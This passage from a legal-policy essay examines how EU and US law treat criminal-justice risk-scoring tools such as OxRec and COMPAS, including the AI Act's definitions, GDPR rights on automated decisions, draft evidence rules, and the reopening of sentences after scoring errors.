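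If the inspectorate's distinction held, an agency might avoid the Act by having experts round a formula's weights to whole points and adopt the result as their own rule. The people scored would face much the same risk of error. An instrument that officers fill in on paper also falls outside the definition because it involves no machine.

A broad definition also has drawbacks. Similar statistics help banks assess borrowers, schools predict which students will drop out and doctors estimate the risk of heart disease. Not all of these uses are high-risk under the Act, but Bijlsma and colleagues warn that the Act could become a law on statistics in general. A narrow definition would leave out formulas that affect people's liberty, even though the Act lists predicting reoffending as high-risk.

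The European Commission's guidelines favour a fairly broad reading, but they aren't binding. Until the EU Court of Justice settles the issue, authorities in the 27 member states may classify the same formula differently. The broad reading seems better for criminal justice, because a wrong score does the same harm whether a neural network or a weighted sum produced it.

### When a person formally decides

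Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid concluded that OxRec, which predicts crime by profiling people, isn't covered by the ban on such systems because a probation officer makes the final risk estimate using other information too. The software's legal status therefore depends on how much the officer contributes, and the reason for the exception would disappear if the officer always copied the score.

Human involvement also limits people's rights under data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A parallel directive applies a similar rule to police and criminal justice authorities. A judge who reads a probation report and then passes sentence hasn't made a solely automated decision, so a defendant usually can't rely on these rules.

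The EU Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders' decisions draw strongly on the score. A Dutch defendant could try the same argument, because some officers told the inspectorate that they gave OxRec as much weight as their own judgement. His case would be weaker than a borrower's, since a judge hears from both sides before deciding.

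In February 2025, the EU court ruled on trade secrets in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, in which a customer could not get a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data produced the result, and that a complex formula isn't enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. Loomis had no such procedure. But this right, too, applies only if the decision counts as automated.

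The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision made by the organisation that uses the system. If a probation service uses the software but a judge passes the sentence, it isn't clear that the right covers the sentence.

Some duties apply even when a person makes the decision. The GDPR required the probation service to assess the privacy risks of all four of its reoffending tools, but the inspectorate found that it had done so for none. Under Dutch data protection guidance, the person who intervenes should also understand how the software shapes the decision, but OxRec's users couldn't see its weights.

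### Rules for evidence and for judges

Loomis also argued that COMPAS would fail the Daubert test, which American judges use to decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a trial. The court didn't decide the point, because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing.

This also limits how much a proposed American rule could help defendants. The federal judiciary published draft Rule 707 for public comment in August 2025. It would hold machine output offered without an expert witness to the same reliability standard as an expert's opinion, with an exemption for simple scientific instruments. The comment period ended in February 2026, and on the usual timetable the rule could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

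Such a rule could help a defendant challenge software that matched his face or analysed a DNA sample, but not a risk score used for bail or sentencing, because the federal rules of evidence don't apply there. Courts could require proof that a score is reliable before accepting it, but they would need a separate rule.

Guidance to judges mostly concerns generative AI, the kind of software that has invented citations in orders judges signed. Interim guidance for the American federal courts, issued in July 2025, warns against delegating decisions to AI and tells users to verify its output and consider whether to disclose its use. Guidance for judges in England and Wales holds them personally responsible for anything produced in their name, but they generally don't have to describe the research behind a judgment.

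Judges have good reasons to keep their preparation private, and nobody expects them to disclose every conversation with a clerk. But a person who doesn't know that software summarised his case can't point out what the summary left out. Unlike a false citation, an omission usually isn't visible in the judge's order.

### Who reopens old cases?

Correcting a fault in risk-scoring software helps only future defendants. In the Dutch case, the Directoraat-Generaal Straffen en Beschermen's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) records that the probation service coordinated the pause in OxRec with prosecutors, the judiciary and the prison service. The note states that probation advice influences decisions about detention and sentencing, but it contains no plan to contact the people the software had scored or to review their cases.

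The probation service's own files would be a much better way to find these people than court rulings, because Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments. If the service has kept each person's answers, it could recalculate every score and list the people whose risk category changes. Those people would have the strongest reason to ask for a review.

Even someone who knows about the error may be unable to reopen the sentence. Dutch law allows a court to revise a final conviction if a new fact would probably have led to an acquittal or to conviction under a less serious provision. The chance of a shorter sentence for the same offence is generally not enough. American defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, but they usually have to show that the judge relied on the error. As Loomis's case shows, a judge can easily answer that the sentence would have been the same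 without it.

Governments can act for a whole group at once. In 2024 the British Parliament passed a law that quashed the convictions of hundreds of Post Office branch managers, which had relied on evidence from faulty accounting software. A flawed risk score casts doubt on the sentence but not the conviction, so a similar law would have to provide for new sentencing hearings instead.

Errors that make someone's risk look too low are even less likely to come to light. The defendant benefits from them and has no reason to complain. A prosecutor could object, but probably has no better access to the formula, and the time for an appeal may have passed. In Ewert's case, the Supreme Court of Canada noted that underestimating risk can undermine the protection of society.

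Most of OxRec's wrong risk categories in the inspectorate's simulation were too low. A system that relies on complaints would miss these errors, and every sentence it corrected would become lighter. Reopening sentences to make them heavier would be unfair to people who did nothing to cause the mistake. For someone still on probation, it would be better to reassess the person now and offer treatment or closer supervision where the law allows it.

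A vehicle recall avoids much of this difficulty because the manufacturer has to find the affected vehicles. Waymo updated every affected car in its school bus recall, and no passenger had to prove that their journey had been dangerous. A probation service could have a similar duty to recalculate the affected scores, tell the people concerned and their lawyers, and report how many cases it had reviewed.

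Correcting a score is still harder than updating a car. New software replaces the old version in a car, but an old score may stay in a person's file and influence later decisions about parole or security. The trial judgment in *Ewert v. Canada (Attorney General) et al* (2015) compared the lasting effect of such a score to "a branding". Someone would have to find and correct every copy, including those held by prisons and courts that never used the software.
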